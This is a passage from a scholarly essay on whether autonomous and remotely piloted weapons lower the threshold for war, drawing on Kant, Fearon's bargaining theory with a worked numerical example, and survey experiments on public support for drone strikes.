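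Strawser himself thought other objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the duty to protect soldiers. Riesen disagrees, and extends the duty to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. If an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as reliably as the average weapon with a human in the loop, he thinks a state would have strong moral reasons to use it. He argues that these reasons are strong enough to justify developing the weapons and opposing a ban for now, though he doesn't claim that they outweigh every objection.

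Foreign civilians might benefit as well. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire or move closer to check whether a person is armed. Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. If a weapon did better than these troops, refusing it would mean more civilian deaths in any war that still took place.

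### Wars that ought to happen

Fear for its soldiers can also keep a government out of a war that it should fight. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu made this argument in 2013, and Ezio Di Nucci examines it in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*. Beauchamp and Savulescu blame aversion to casualties for the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda. They argue that the same aversion made NATO's intervention in Kosovo less effective and more dangerous to civilians. If drones removed the danger to the intervening side, governments might carry out more and better humanitarian interventions.

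Di Nucci accepts this but thinks the more interesting question is whether these interventions would make up for the other wars that a lower threshold allows. The answer depends on which wars the fear of casualties prevents. A country under invasion will usually fight even if it expects heavy losses. The fear matters more when leaders see something to gain from a war but not enough to justify losing many of their own soldiers. This may be true both of rescuing foreigners from a massacre and of toppling an inconvenient government, and safer weapons would make both easier. Leaders usually have more to gain from toppling a government, so rescues would probably be a minority of the additional wars. However, one successful rescue during a genocide on the scale of Rwanda's could save more lives than are lost in many small wars.

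Kant would not have counted most of these interventions as a benefit. He held that no state should interfere by force in another's constitution or government, and he allowed outside help only when a country had already split into two rival states. Few defenders of humanitarian intervention would accept this rule, because it would protect a government that was massacring its own people.

Di Nucci also questions the assumption that drones make war easier because they save soldiers. In a May 2013 speech, Barack Obama defended drones by arguing that conventional operations would make Americans look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Di Nucci adds that local authorities may accept drones more readily than troops, that drone strikes are harder for journalists to report on, and that they avoid some of the laws and procedures that govern other operations. A government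 could therefore find drones convenient even if revenge attacks on its civilians left its people less safe overall. Di Nucci has no evidence that this has happened, and he admits that Obama's public words may not have reflected his real reasons.

If he is right, Dawes could be wrong about the cause and still right that wars become easier. Putting soldiers back in danger would be a poor remedy for a problem of secrecy and weak legal control. The threshold for using force can also fall without drones. Conetta (2002), in *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War*, argued that American policymakers had accepted a lower threshold since the Cold War, partly because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

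### Body armour and medics

Any technology that makes fighting safer might make it more tempting. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that this argument seems to imply a ban on body armour and medics. Riesen makes the same objection about safer technology in general. Horowitz (2016) writes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that piloted aircraft and artillery that could fire from a distance once raised similar fears.

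The objection refutes the view that it is always wrong to lower the threshold for war, but Dawes and Asaro don't need that view. Body armour might make a government slightly more willing to fight and still be worth having, because it saves many soldiers and hardly changes the decision. A technology that made a government much more willing to fight might not be worth having, even if it also saved soldiers.

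Even with armour and medics, a government expects some of its soldiers to die, and its leaders will have to explain those deaths. If it sends a force without people, they will have no such deaths to explain. Going from a few deaths to none may matter more than going from many to a few, but that depends on how voters and leaders behave, which moral theory can't establish.

Armour also protects soldiers without attacking anyone. An autonomous weapon protects them by killing in their place, so foreign civilians have more reason to object to it. A commander who has armour in store but sends soldiers into battle without it wrongs those particular soldiers. A government that decides in peacetime not to develop a weapon doesn't abandon anyone so directly, although soldiers may later die because of its decision.

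### Soldiers as a means of restraint

Bogosian finds something distasteful in the idea that ordinary soldiers like him should die so that other people can influence the political system. Kant objected to standing armies for a similar reason. Paying men to kill or be killed, he wrote, seems to use them as "mere machines and tools" of the state. A government that kept its soldiers in danger so that their deaths would restrain it from going to war would also be using them this way. The citizens of Kant's republic differ because they decide whether to put themselves in danger.

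A supporter of the restraint could reply that it aims to prevent deaths, since soldiers who stay at home are safe. But the danger deters war only if it is real, and some wars will happen anyway, killing soldiers whom the weapons could have saved. The fact that these soldiers volunteered does not justify this, because they agreed to risks that their country's defence might require, and probably not to risks that their government could have avoided but kept as a check on itself.

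Soldiers may benefit when the danger they face holds back war. Suppose a soldier has a 2 percent chance of dying in each war, and body armour cuts this to 1 percent. If the government fights three wars instead of one because of the armour, his total risk rises to about 3 percent. He could reasonably prefer one war without armour. But if a machine replaces him entirely, he faces no danger however many wars there are. Keeping him at risk would then benefit foreigners at his expense, so the objection that this uses soldiers as a means is stronger against refusing autonomous weapons than against refusing armour. The objection is weaker if soldiers could be equally safe without autonomous weapons, as they often are when they fly drones from another continent.

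### What autonomy adds to remote control

Bogosian and Riesen point out that the threshold argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones. If governments fight more readily when their soldiers are safe, drones have already had that effect, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not undo it. This is a good objection as far as danger to soldiers is concerned, and to answer it, opponents of autonomous weapons have to show that autonomy weakens some other restraint.

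The best candidate is the number of people a government needs. With remotely piloted drones, a large increase in attacks requires many more people. One reader replied to Bogosian that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, a 2010 interview, Asaro described the political danger that robot armies could let small groups dominate larger populations, or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. According to Asaro, Hannah Arendt thought this made robot armies potentially more insidious than atomic weapons.

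The despot in *Perpetual Peace* could ignore what his subjects wanted, but he still needed thousands of them to fight. If enough deserted or refused, he could not wage war. Autonomous weapons would weaken that limit, so they might matter most in countries where voters never had much say. They would not remove it completely, because people would still have to build, maintain and launch the machines.

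Autonomous weapons can also operate without a communications link. An enemy can cut a remotely piloted drone off from its pilot by jamming the radio link, so remote control works best against opponents that can't jam signals. Autonomy would let a government attack stronger opponents without risking its crews. Such wars would differ from the asymmetric ones Dawes expects, and the risk of retaliation would still discourage them.

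Remotely controlled weapons still harm some of the people who operate them. Horowitz cites research in which drone pilots suffered post-traumatic stress disorder at rates similar to cockpit pilots. Autonomous weapons would reduce this harm by requiring fewer crews, which Riesen counts as a reason to use them. The harm probably never did much to restrain war, because pilots' trauma is far less visible to voters than soldiers' deaths.

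The effect on responsibility could be more serious. When an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, the blame may fall on its designers, testers and regulators instead of on a young soldier. Riesen welcomes this. He imagines a strike that would kill three wanted terrorists and three civilians. He would rather have a panel of eleven people vote on it than leave the decision to one commander, even if the panel were no more likely to be right. He argues that guilt becomes disproportionately worse for a person as it grows, just as one person feeling 100 units of pain is worse than 100 people each feeling one.

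Sharing the guilt may be better for the people who decide, but not obviously for the people they might kill, because guilt that nobody feels strongly is less likely to stop anyone. Riesen accepts that shared responsibility might lead drone pilots to kill unjustly more often, and replies that it can't affect the behaviour of a machine. This reply doesn't cover the officials who decide whether to go to war. Horowitz describes the fear that leaders will not feel responsible for using force if they don't understand how the machine makes decisions and don't have to answer for what it does. He discusses one solution, holding commanders accountable for their machines' war crimes, as they generally are for those of their units. That would make commanders more careful about using the weapons but would do little to restrain the leaders who start a war.

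How much difference autonomy makes also depends on the weapon. Horowitz distinguishes between munitions such as the Harpy, platforms such as aircraft that choose and fire at targets, and planning systems that could direct a whole operation. A person still decides to launch each Harpy, so it saves little labour and leaves a fairly clear line of responsibility. The worries about numbers and blame apply more to platforms that can attack repeatedly. They would be greatest for a planning system, which might help decide whether to fight. In 2016, Horowitz knew of no such system, even in development.

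### Refusing the weapons or restraining their owners

The threshold argument alone is too weak to show that governments should refuse autonomous weapons. It better supports adding political checks on their use. Where those checks are missing or weak, governments should weigh the lives the weapons save against the harm of making war easier to start.

If remotely piloted drones can keep soldiers just as safe, a ban on autonomous weapons would not endanger soldiers to restrain war, but it would not restore the fear for their lives that discourages war either. Supporters of a ban would have to rely on what autonomy adds, mainly the power to fight with few people's cooperation. That is a serious reason to refuse large autonomous forces that a handful of people could direct, but a poor one for refusing a Harpy. Asaro wants an international ban on autonomous lethal systems and significant human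 involvement in every use of lethal force. Such a rule would keep governments dependent on people, provided it bound the governments that most want to do without them.

Political checks don't require anyone to stay in danger. A legislature could insist on a vote before a government used autonomous weapons abroad, limit its permission to a fixed time, and make it report the deaths it caused. The legislature could also raise a tax to pay for each war, which would preserve one of the costs that Kant expected to make citizens cautious. These measures would address the secrecy and loose procedures that worry Di Nucci. They would work less well for foreign civilians, who have no vote in the attacking country. Voters may also approve a war in which they lose nothing.

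Autonomous weapons could save soldiers and civilians in wars that would have happened anyway, and could let a government stop some massacres. Even a government with good checks would have to weigh these benefits against the deaths and other harm in unjust wars that it would have avoided without the weapons. The number of those wars depends partly on later leaders, and the officials who buy the weapons can't choose who they will be.

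## Formal theory: how a cheaper war changes bargaining between states

Dawes expects governments that suffer smaller losses in war to fight more often, but their opponents may make concessions instead of fighting. Whether smaller losses lead to more wars or only to harsher demands depends on why states sometimes fail to reach a deal.

### Why states usually settle

War destroys lives and property that both sides could have kept if they had agreed on the outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from agreeing. In one of his examples, two states can divide $100 between them, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, because an even chance of winning $100 is worth $50 and fighting costs $20. Both would be better off with any division that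 gave each more than $30. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range.

Suppose new weapons cut one state's cost of war from $20 to $5. War is now worth $45 to that state, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. Its opponent will still settle for $30. Before, a deal could give the better-armed state anywhere from $30 to $70, and now the range is $45 to $70. That range is narrower, but it still contains many deals that both states would prefer to war. The lower cost lets the better-armed state hold out for better terms, but it doesn't explain why the two states would fight.

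This is a problem for the simplest version of Dawes's argument, in which a government goes to war once it expects to gain more than it loses. By Fearon's reasoning, the government could do better still by making a deal, which would avoid even the small cost of fighting.

The result requires a prize that states can divide and leaders who don't enjoy gambling. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to share, but Fearon notes that states can pay each other for them, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska. He also treats each state as a single decision-maker who bears the deaths and expense of war. Many leaders leave these to soldiers and citizens, which Fearon sets aside but thinks matters a great deal in practice. Sparing soldiers would affect an elected president's decision much more than that of a ruler like Kant's despot.

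### What prevents a deal

A state knows how much it is willing to suffer in a war, but its opponent can only guess. The opponent can't find out by asking, because a state that wants good terms will claim to be ready to fight whether it is or not. In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster, so the warning did little to change their minds.

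States can also disagree about who would win. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a state that reveals its real strengths helps the enemy prepare for them. If both states in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80 and no division could satisfy both.

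Autonomous weapons could cause this kind of disagreement even if they worked perfectly. Much of their performance depends on software, which rivals can't judge from satellite photographs the way they can count tanks. A government that revealed its software to prove its strength would also show its rivals what to defend against.

A deal can also fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail in this way. Suppose a state learns that its rival will soon have a huge autonomous army. The rival may sincerely promise not to exploit its new strength, but once it has the army, nothing will hold it to the promise. The first state may prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Autonomous weapons would then have caused a war without weakening either of Dawes's two restraints, and the state that started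 it might have expected to lose many soldiers.

### A worked example

When one state is unsure how much the other is willing to suffer, reducing the losses from war can make fighting more likely. The following invented example uses Fearon's game, in which one state makes a single demand and the other either gives in or fights.

The prize is worth 100, and both sides know that the attacker would win a war with probability 0.6. War costs the attacker *a* and the defender *c*. The defender knows *c*, but the attacker knows only that it lies between 0 and *C*, with every value equally likely.

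Before costs, war is worth 60 to the attacker and 40 to the defender. Suppose the attacker demands 60 + *d*. The defender keeps 40 − *d* if it gives in and gets 40 − *c* on average if it fights. It therefore fights when *c* is less than *d*, which happens with probability *d*/*C*.

The attacker gets 60 + *d* if the defender gives in, and 60 − *a* on average if there is a war. Weighting these by their chances gives the attacker an average of 60 + *d* − *d*(*d* + *a*)/*C*. A higher demand brings in more when it succeeds, but it also makes war more likely. The best balance is at *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2, which makes the chance of war:

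(1 − *a*/*C*)/2

This holds as long as *a* is no greater than *C*. If *a* is greater, the attacker demands only 60 and the defender gives in.

Let *C* be 40 and *a* be 20, with 14 of *a* for losses among the attacker's soldiers, 4 for the political damage from killing foreign civilians, and 2 for money. The attacker demands 70, and the chance of war is 25 percent. Now suppose autonomous weapons take the soldiers out of danger and lead voters to believe that few civilians will die, so *a* falls to the 2 for money. The attacker then demands 79, and the chance of war rises to 47.5 percent.

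Each point off the attacker's cost adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of war. Sparing only the soldiers would have raised that chance to 42.5 percent, and removing only the political cost of civilian deaths would have raised it to 30 percent. Sparing soldiers has the larger effect only because the example assigns 14 points to concern for soldiers and 4 to concern for civilians.

| | Attacker's cost (*a*) | Defender's highest possible cost (*C*) | Demand | Chance of war | Attacker's expected cost | Defender's expected cost | Total |
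|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at risk | 20 | 40 | 70 | 25% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Attacker uses machines | 2 | 40 | 79 | 47.5% | 0.95 | 4.51 | 5.46 |
| Both costs halved | 10 | 20 | 65 | 25% | 2.50 | 0.63 | 3.13 |

When both *a* and *C* fall by half, the chance of war stays at 25 percent. The attacker is more willing to risk war, but the defender is also more willing to resist, so the attacker demands less. In this model, the danger comes from one side's costs falling while the other's stay high, which fits Dawes's prediction that wars against states without the technology will become especially common.

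The attacker's chance of winning doesn't appear in the formula. If better weapons raised it from 0.6 to 0.8 and both sides knew this, the attacker would demand 20 more, and war would be just as likely as before. To judge whether a new weapon will lead to more wars, a state should therefore consider how many losses it prevents as well as how many battles it helps win.

The example assumes an existing dispute, but cheaper war can also start one. Suppose the attacker keeps 65 if it makes no demand. If war costs it 20, its best demand is worth only 62.5 on average, so it makes none. If war costs it 2, its best demand is 79, which is worth about 69 on average. It makes that demand and accepts a 47.5 percent risk of war, in a dispute it would not have started at the higher cost. This case is closest to what Dawes means, because the government's threshold for war has fallen.

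The model gives only the probability that a dispute leads to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's work, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the worked example, a quarter of disputes led to war even when soldiers were still at risk, so nobody could be sure that the machines had caused any particular later war. Their effect would be visible only across many disputes.

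### More wars, but not always more harm

Bogosian, the former artilleryman who objected to the threshold argument, warns that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more expected harm, because the wars may also become less severe. In the worked example, the total expected cost falls even though wars become nearly twice as frequent. With soldiers at risk, the chance of war is 25 percent and a war costs the attacker 20 and the defender 5 on average, so the expected cost is 6.25. With machines, the chance rises to 47.5 percent, but a war costs the attacker 2 and the defender 9.5 on average, so the expected cost is about 5.46.

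But the defender now bears most of it. Its expected cost rises from 1.25 to about 4.51, partly because there are more wars and partly because the higher demand provokes defenders who have more to lose from fighting. The defender also keeps less when it gives in, 21 instead of 30, and a count of wars alone would miss this loss. Across war and peace, it ends up with about 25.5 on average, down from 31.25.

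The total is lower only because the attacker's political cost, originally four points, disappeared when voters came to believe that the weapons were clean. If that belief is mistaken, the total still falls even though no civilian is any safer. If the political cost is left out of both totals, the expected cost rises slightly, from 5.25 to 5.46.

The result also depends on how well the old costs prevented war. If war had originally cost the attacker 36, the chance of war would have been only 5 percent and the expected total cost 1.85. Cutting the attacker's cost to 2 would then have almost tripled that total. Bogosian's distinction is correct, but it doesn't show that the harm will fall. Removing the fear of losses is most likely to increase total harm where that fear has kept the peace.

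### Weaker opponents and equals

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces would. They expect many weapons to fall short of this standard but want to show that the danger remains even if the weapons meet it. In their view the danger grows as the weapons improve, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

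The expected effects of autonomous weapons depend on whether the opponent is much weaker or an equal. When a powerful state invades a much weaker one, using machines would mean fewer deaths among the invader's own people and so less backlash at home. Between equals, machines would make it easier to start small clashes, which could grow into a larger war.

Their account of weaker opponents resembles the worked example, where only the attacker's cost falls. But they don't consider that a weaker state might give in. If the attacker knew exactly how much the defender was willing to suffer, it could demand the most the defender would concede without fighting, and cheaper war would never lead to more wars. Their prediction holds only if the attacker is unsure of the defender's limit, or if one side can't trust the other's promises. Both conditions are common, so this gap doesn't refute their argument.

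In the table, halving both sides' costs left the chance of war unchanged, which seems to count against their account of equals. But halving *C* also halved the attacker's uncertainty about the defender's cost. Machines might instead save each side a known number of soldiers and leave the remaining cost as uncertain as before. If the defender's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between *L* and *L* + *W*, the chance of war becomes (1 − (*a* + *L*)/*W*)/2, as long as this is not negative.

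Suppose the attacker's losses in a war would be 20 and the defender's would be somewhere between 10 and 50. The chance of war is then 12.5 percent. If machines reduce each side's losses by 10, the attacker's fall to 10 and the defender's to between 0 and 40. The chance of war triples to 37.5 percent, even though the reduction is the same for both sides. So Simmons-Edler and colleagues could be right about equals, provided that rivals get no better at judging each other as their losses fall.

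Small clashes matter mainly because they might grow into large wars. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, treats the frequency and the intensity of confrontations as separate questions, and the two could move in opposite directions. Bogosian expects incidents to escalate less often if the first losses are machines. In an invented example, each of 10 clashes kills 5,000 people and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of growing into a war that kills another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 550,000, of which 500,000 come from the possible large war. If machines double the number of clashes but cut the deaths in each to 1,000, the expected number rises to 1.02 million. The chance that each clash escalates would have to fall by almost half to keep the expected number at 550,000.

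This calculation depends mainly on whether people who lose a machine are much less inclined to escalate than people who lose a crew. The lives that machines save in small clashes hardly affect it.

### Why cheap wars may settle less

In the model so far, war is a single costly gamble that ends the dispute. In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that machines could make wars less conclusive as well as more frequent. He uses bargaining theory without equations and writes mostly about remotely piloted vehicles.

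In his account, fighting ends disputes partly because each side learns about the other. A battle shows who has the better forces, and a willingness to suffer losses shows who cares more about the outcome. A battle between machines can show who has the better forces, but it reveals little about resolve, because neither side has risked what it values most. The losing side can refuse to give in, build more machines and try again.

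The same problem affects threats. Fearon notes that a signal of resolve is convincing only if a less determined state might be unwilling to send it. Stationing soldiers in a threatened country can work this way, because a government that didn't care about the country would be unlikely to risk their lives for it. But a government that is bluffing could send machines, since this wouldn't put its soldiers at risk. Gartzke suggests an opponent might even conclude that a state willing to risk only machines doesn't care very much. Protecting soldiers could therefore make it harder to convince an opponent of a state's resolve without fighting.

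Gartzke's argument supports the half of Dawes's claim about the length of wars. He expects wars to last longer when a state with machines fights an opponent without them, because the weaker side will avoid battles it can't win and wait for the stronger side to lose interest. A government that loses only machines also finds it easier to keep fighting.

Gartzke's prediction about frequency is less clear. He writes that conflict will become more frequent to the extent that machines lower its costs, but elsewhere he says that automation should mainly change where conflicts happen. He expects some weak states to see that they can't win and give in, while powerful states use force in places that weren't previously worth their soldiers' lives. Both effects could occur together, and the number of wars would then depend on which was larger, but Gartzke doesn't estimate either.

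He also thinks machines could bring back conquest. Controlling a hostile population takes a lot of people, which made occupation expensive and helped make conquest unattractive in the twentieth century. Cheap ground robots that could patrol streets would reduce that need. Autonomy would matter more here than in an air campaign because an occupying force has to be in many places at once. If each robot needed a remote operator, the occupier would need almost as many people as before.

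### Retaliation and other costs that could return

If an attacker's soldiers are out of reach, its opponent can target other people instead. Gartzke expects weaker opponents to turn to terrorism and other attacks on civilians, as do Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Gartzke reasons that a destroyed machine is simply replaced, while a few human deaths may persuade a government with little at stake to leave. His example is Bill Clinton's decision to withdraw from Somalia after 18 Americans died in Mogadishu.

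Suppose the defender in the worked example can strike back at the attacker's population, adding 10 to the attacker's cost. If the attacker foresees this, its cost is 12 instead of 2, and the chance of war is 35 percent, which is lower than the 47.5 percent without retaliation but still higher than the original 25 percent. Retaliation restores part of the lost restraint by putting the attacker's civilians in danger instead of its soldiers.

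If the attacker doesn't foresee the retaliation, it still demands 79 and the chance of war stays at 47.5 percent. The expected total cost is then about 10.2, up from 6.25 when soldiers were at risk. This mistake seems likely, because generals plan for losses on the battlefield, while terrorist attacks may come years later and in another country. The prospect of revenge therefore restrains an attacker less than danger to its soldiers does, even if the revenge eventually kills as many people.

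A more hopeful reply is that potential victims can acquire autonomous weapons too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the weapons to spread widely because the software is easy to copy and the computer chips are ordinary. If the defender's possible cost fell from a range of 0 to 40 to a range of 0 to 4, an attacker with a cost of 2 would demand only 61, and the chance of war would return to 25 percent, undoing the effect of the attacker's own weapons. They also concede that if an aggressive power built a force without people that no other defence could stop, its rivals might have to build one as well to deter it.

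Deterrence of this kind works only if the defender's losses from war fall as steeply as the attacker's. That is unlikely for a poor country fighting on its own soil, since its cities and civilians remain within reach. The weapons also won't spread everywhere at once, so a state that gets them first has a temporary advantage and a reason to press its demands before others catch up. The period while the technology is spreading could be more dangerous than the time before or after it.

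Lost machines also cost money. The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed American jet that can fly alongside piloted aircraft, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that its maker puts the price at $2 million to $5 million each. Losing a hundred would cost $200 million to $500 million, a small expense for a large military. In the worked example, lost machines would have to add 18 to the attacker's cost to bring the chance of war back to 25 percent, as much as the soldiers' lives and the political damage from civilian deaths combined. A military that buys machines because they are cheap to lose is unlikely to value them that highly.

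Machines too important for a state to lose would be an exception. Gartzke points to the battle fleets of the First World War, which spent most of the war in port because Britain and Germany thought them too valuable to risk. A government might be just as cautious with an autonomous force on which its country's survival depended, but it would not be with large numbers of cheap drones.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the risk of conflict arises even under strict human control, as long as machines replace people on the battlefield. Autonomous weapons would still reduce costs further than remotely piloted drones do, because they need fewer people. According to *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), the US Air Force needs 210 people to operate a group of four Reaper drones over 24 hours, including pilots, sensor operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers. Autonomous weapons could do without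 most of the pilots and sensor operators, but the number of analysts and lawyers would depend on how carefully a government checked what the weapons attacked.

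## Survey experiments: support for force when no soldiers are at risk

In the worked example of bargaining, danger to soldiers made up 14 of the 20 points the attacker would lose by fighting, but the 14 was invented. In a democracy, the real number depends largely on voters. Replacing soldiers with machines reduces a government's political risk from war a lot if voters would turn against it for losing soldiers, but much less if they hardly care which weapon it uses.

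Ordinary polls can't show whether people support force more when no soldiers are at risk. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) lists thirteen American polls from 2012 and 2013 in which between 53 and 83 percent of respondents supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists abroad. Those respondents may have liked drones because the pilots were safe or because they thought drones were accurate, and some may have supported any attack on terrorists.

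A survey experiment can separate these reasons because researchers randomly choose which weapon each respondent reads about, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics and every other trait. If 60 percent of one group supports a drone strike and 50 percent of another supports sending troops, the different wording probably caused the gap, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

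### Drones, troops and crewed aircraft

In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, respondents read a mock news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Depending on the version, the United States would use missiles from remotely piloted drones, bombs from crewed aircraft, or paratroopers. In the drone version, respondents also read that no American personnel would be at risk, and in the aircraft version, that the militants probably had no weapons that could hit the planes. Respondents then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

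Walsh and Schulzke gave the stories to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and to 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are younger and more liberal than the average American. Many people in every group supported the attack, but support was lower for attacks with paratroopers than for attacks with drones. In the representative sample, people who read about paratroopers had 28 percent lower odds of giving the strongest approval, after adjustment for party, age and other characteristics. If half of those who read about drones gave the strongest approval, about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers would.

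The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 to 46 percent lower odds. Without the adjustment, the gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap was somewhat larger among the Mechanical Turk workers. Support for drones did not differ significantly from support for crewed aircraft in either sample.

Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but the choice of weapon made little difference to how likely they thought the attack was to succeed or to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that people preferred drones because drones kept Americans safe. They acknowledged that this evidence was weaker because the stories themselves had described the risk to Americans.

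Another of their experiments did not mention military casualties. A representative sample of 1,000 adults imagined being the US defence secretary and made five choices, each between two planned attacks. The attacks varied at random in six features, including the weapon, the target, the chance of success and the risk to civilians. Respondents again preferred drones to ground troops, but had no significant preference between drones and crewed aircraft. Republicans were keener on attacking in general than Democrats, but supporters of both parties preferred drones to troops. The weapon mattered less than a good chance of success or a high risk of killing civilians.

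These respondents supported drones and crewed aircraft about equally, but afterwards rated crewed aircraft as considerably more dangerous to American personnel. This is some evidence against the view that danger to personnel explains the preference. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans see all air attacks as fairly safe because their recent enemies have rarely shot down a plane. People may also dislike ground attacks for reasons other than casualties, such as a fear of being drawn into a longer war.

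A government seems to gain most of the extra support for force by keeping troops off the ground, and crewed aircraft already let it do that, so autonomous aircraft would probably add little. Autonomous ground robots could add more because they might do work that now requires infantry, but no participants in these experiments read about such robots.

### Which missions gain the most support

Walsh and Schulzke also varied the purpose of the attack, this time with Mechanical Turk workers. They wrote twelve stories, combining the same three kinds of force with four purposes, and about 300 people read each one. Depending on the story, the United States attacked al Qaeda, stopped Yemen from firing missiles at oil tankers, saved a friendly government from rebels, or stopped Yemen's army from committing atrocities against minorities.

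Respondents supported using drones more than ground troops for every purpose, but the gap varied. When troops replaced drones, approval fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the cases of the tankers, the rebels and the atrocities. It fell by only about half as much for the attack on al Qaeda, which respondents considered the most important problem. They supported sending troops against al Qaeda more than using drones for any other purpose.

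This pattern fits Dawes's argument better than the average effect does. When people feel threatened, they accept danger to soldiers, so removing that danger changes their support for force only a little, but it has more effect when the war seems optional. Beauchamp and Savulescu were right that drones could make humanitarian intervention more popular, but drones increased support about as much for propping up a friendly government.

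Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones would make people support attacks that were unlikely to succeed, or attacks when there were promising alternatives to force. Respondents remained reluctant even when drones were available. This result also counts against Dawes, because if drones had greatly lowered the public's threshold for war, weak reasons for fighting should have become more acceptable.

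Walsh and Schulzke think the extra support would only decide whether a country goes to war when opinion is closely divided. A shift of 8 points would turn 46 percent support into a majority, but it would not change which side had the majority if support started at 30 or 70 percent. More than 70 percent of Americans favoured invading Iraq in 2003, so the Bush administration did not need drones to gain majority support.

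### What people infer from the choice of weapon

These experiments are supposed to change only the weapon, but readers can use the weapon to infer other details of the story. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe this as a general flaw in the method. When researchers tell people that an imaginary country is a democracy, for example, people also change their beliefs about where in the world it is. A difference between the groups may come from these assumptions rather than from what the researchers meant to test. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it makes the groups alike only before they read the story.

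Jared McDonald and Walsh himself applied this criticism to the drone experiments in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020). They argue that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that would be especially dangerous for ground troops. People who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a more dangerous mission than people who read about a ground attack. The two groups would then be judging different conflicts, even though they read the same description of the conflict.

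The inference could distort the results in either direction. Someone who reads that the government is using drones may assume that the enemy is dangerous and think it more important to attack, which would make drones look more popular than they are. But someone who reads that the government is sending paratroopers may assume that the mission is fairly safe and support it more for that reason, which would make the preference for drones look too small. McDonald and Walsh suspected that the earlier research had overstated the effect.

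Researchers can try to prevent such inferences in several ways. Dafoe and colleagues found that encouraging people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Spelling out background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but people still made different assumptions about the rest. A more promising method is to add an accident to the story so that the feature being tested seems to arise by chance. People who believe the accident have no reason to infer anything else from that feature.

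In three experiments based on Walsh and Schulzke's design, McDonald and Walsh led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops, so respondents could not infer anything about the enemy or the mission from the choice. Support for the attack did not differ between people who read about drones and people who read about troops.

This seriously challenges the earlier finding. Troops sent because of the weather are still in more danger than drone pilots, so if people had supported drones mainly because nobody would die flying them, they should still have preferred drones. They didn't, which suggests that some or all of the earlier preference came from their assumptions about the mission.

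Three experiments that found no difference are more convincing than one, but they could all have missed a small effect. Suppose that 50 percent of people would support a drone strike and 42 percent would support a ground attack. By the standard calculation, an experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, and nearly 2,500 in each group for a gap of 4 points.

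The weather story also implies that commanders would have been content to use either weapon, which could reassure readers that the danger to the troops was acceptable. Dafoe and colleagues warn that adding a chance event to a scenario can create new problems. Here, the weather story excludes the situation that worries Dawes most, in which a government attacks only because it doesn't have to send soldiers.

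McDonald and Walsh's results therefore cast doubt on the earlier work's explanation, that voters are less willing to fight because they are concerned for their soldiers, but they do not refute everything in that work. Voters who hear a real president announce a drone strike will also make assumptions about the mission, and support based on those assumptions is just as real. The reason for their support would matter more as autonomous weapons became common. If a government used them for nearly every attack, voters could infer nothing about a particular mission from that choice, and any support that came from such inferences would disappear.

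### Choosing the aircraft and choosing to attack

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed 2,148 American adults in November 2015 for *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre works. Most earlier polls had asked only whether people approved of drone strikes. Schneider and Macdonald let respondents choose uncrewed aircraft, crewed aircraft, either or neither, and varied the danger described in the scenario.

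Danger to air crews had by far the largest effect on which aircraft people chose. When the enemy had advanced missiles and fighter jets, 58 percent chose uncrewed aircraft. When the enemy could not threaten the crews, only 23 percent did, and more people chose crewed aircraft or accepted either kind. The share who wanted no strike at all did not change significantly.

When the operation mattered little to national security, people tended to reject the strike whichever aircraft carried it out, rather than switch to drones. Schneider and Macdonald took this as evidence against the fear that drones make the public support conflicts it would otherwise avoid. In a shorter account, they also wrote that the public is "driven by a desire to mitigate casualties". The two conclusions are compatible, because wanting to limit casualties can affect which aircraft people prefer without changing their minds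 about whether to attack.

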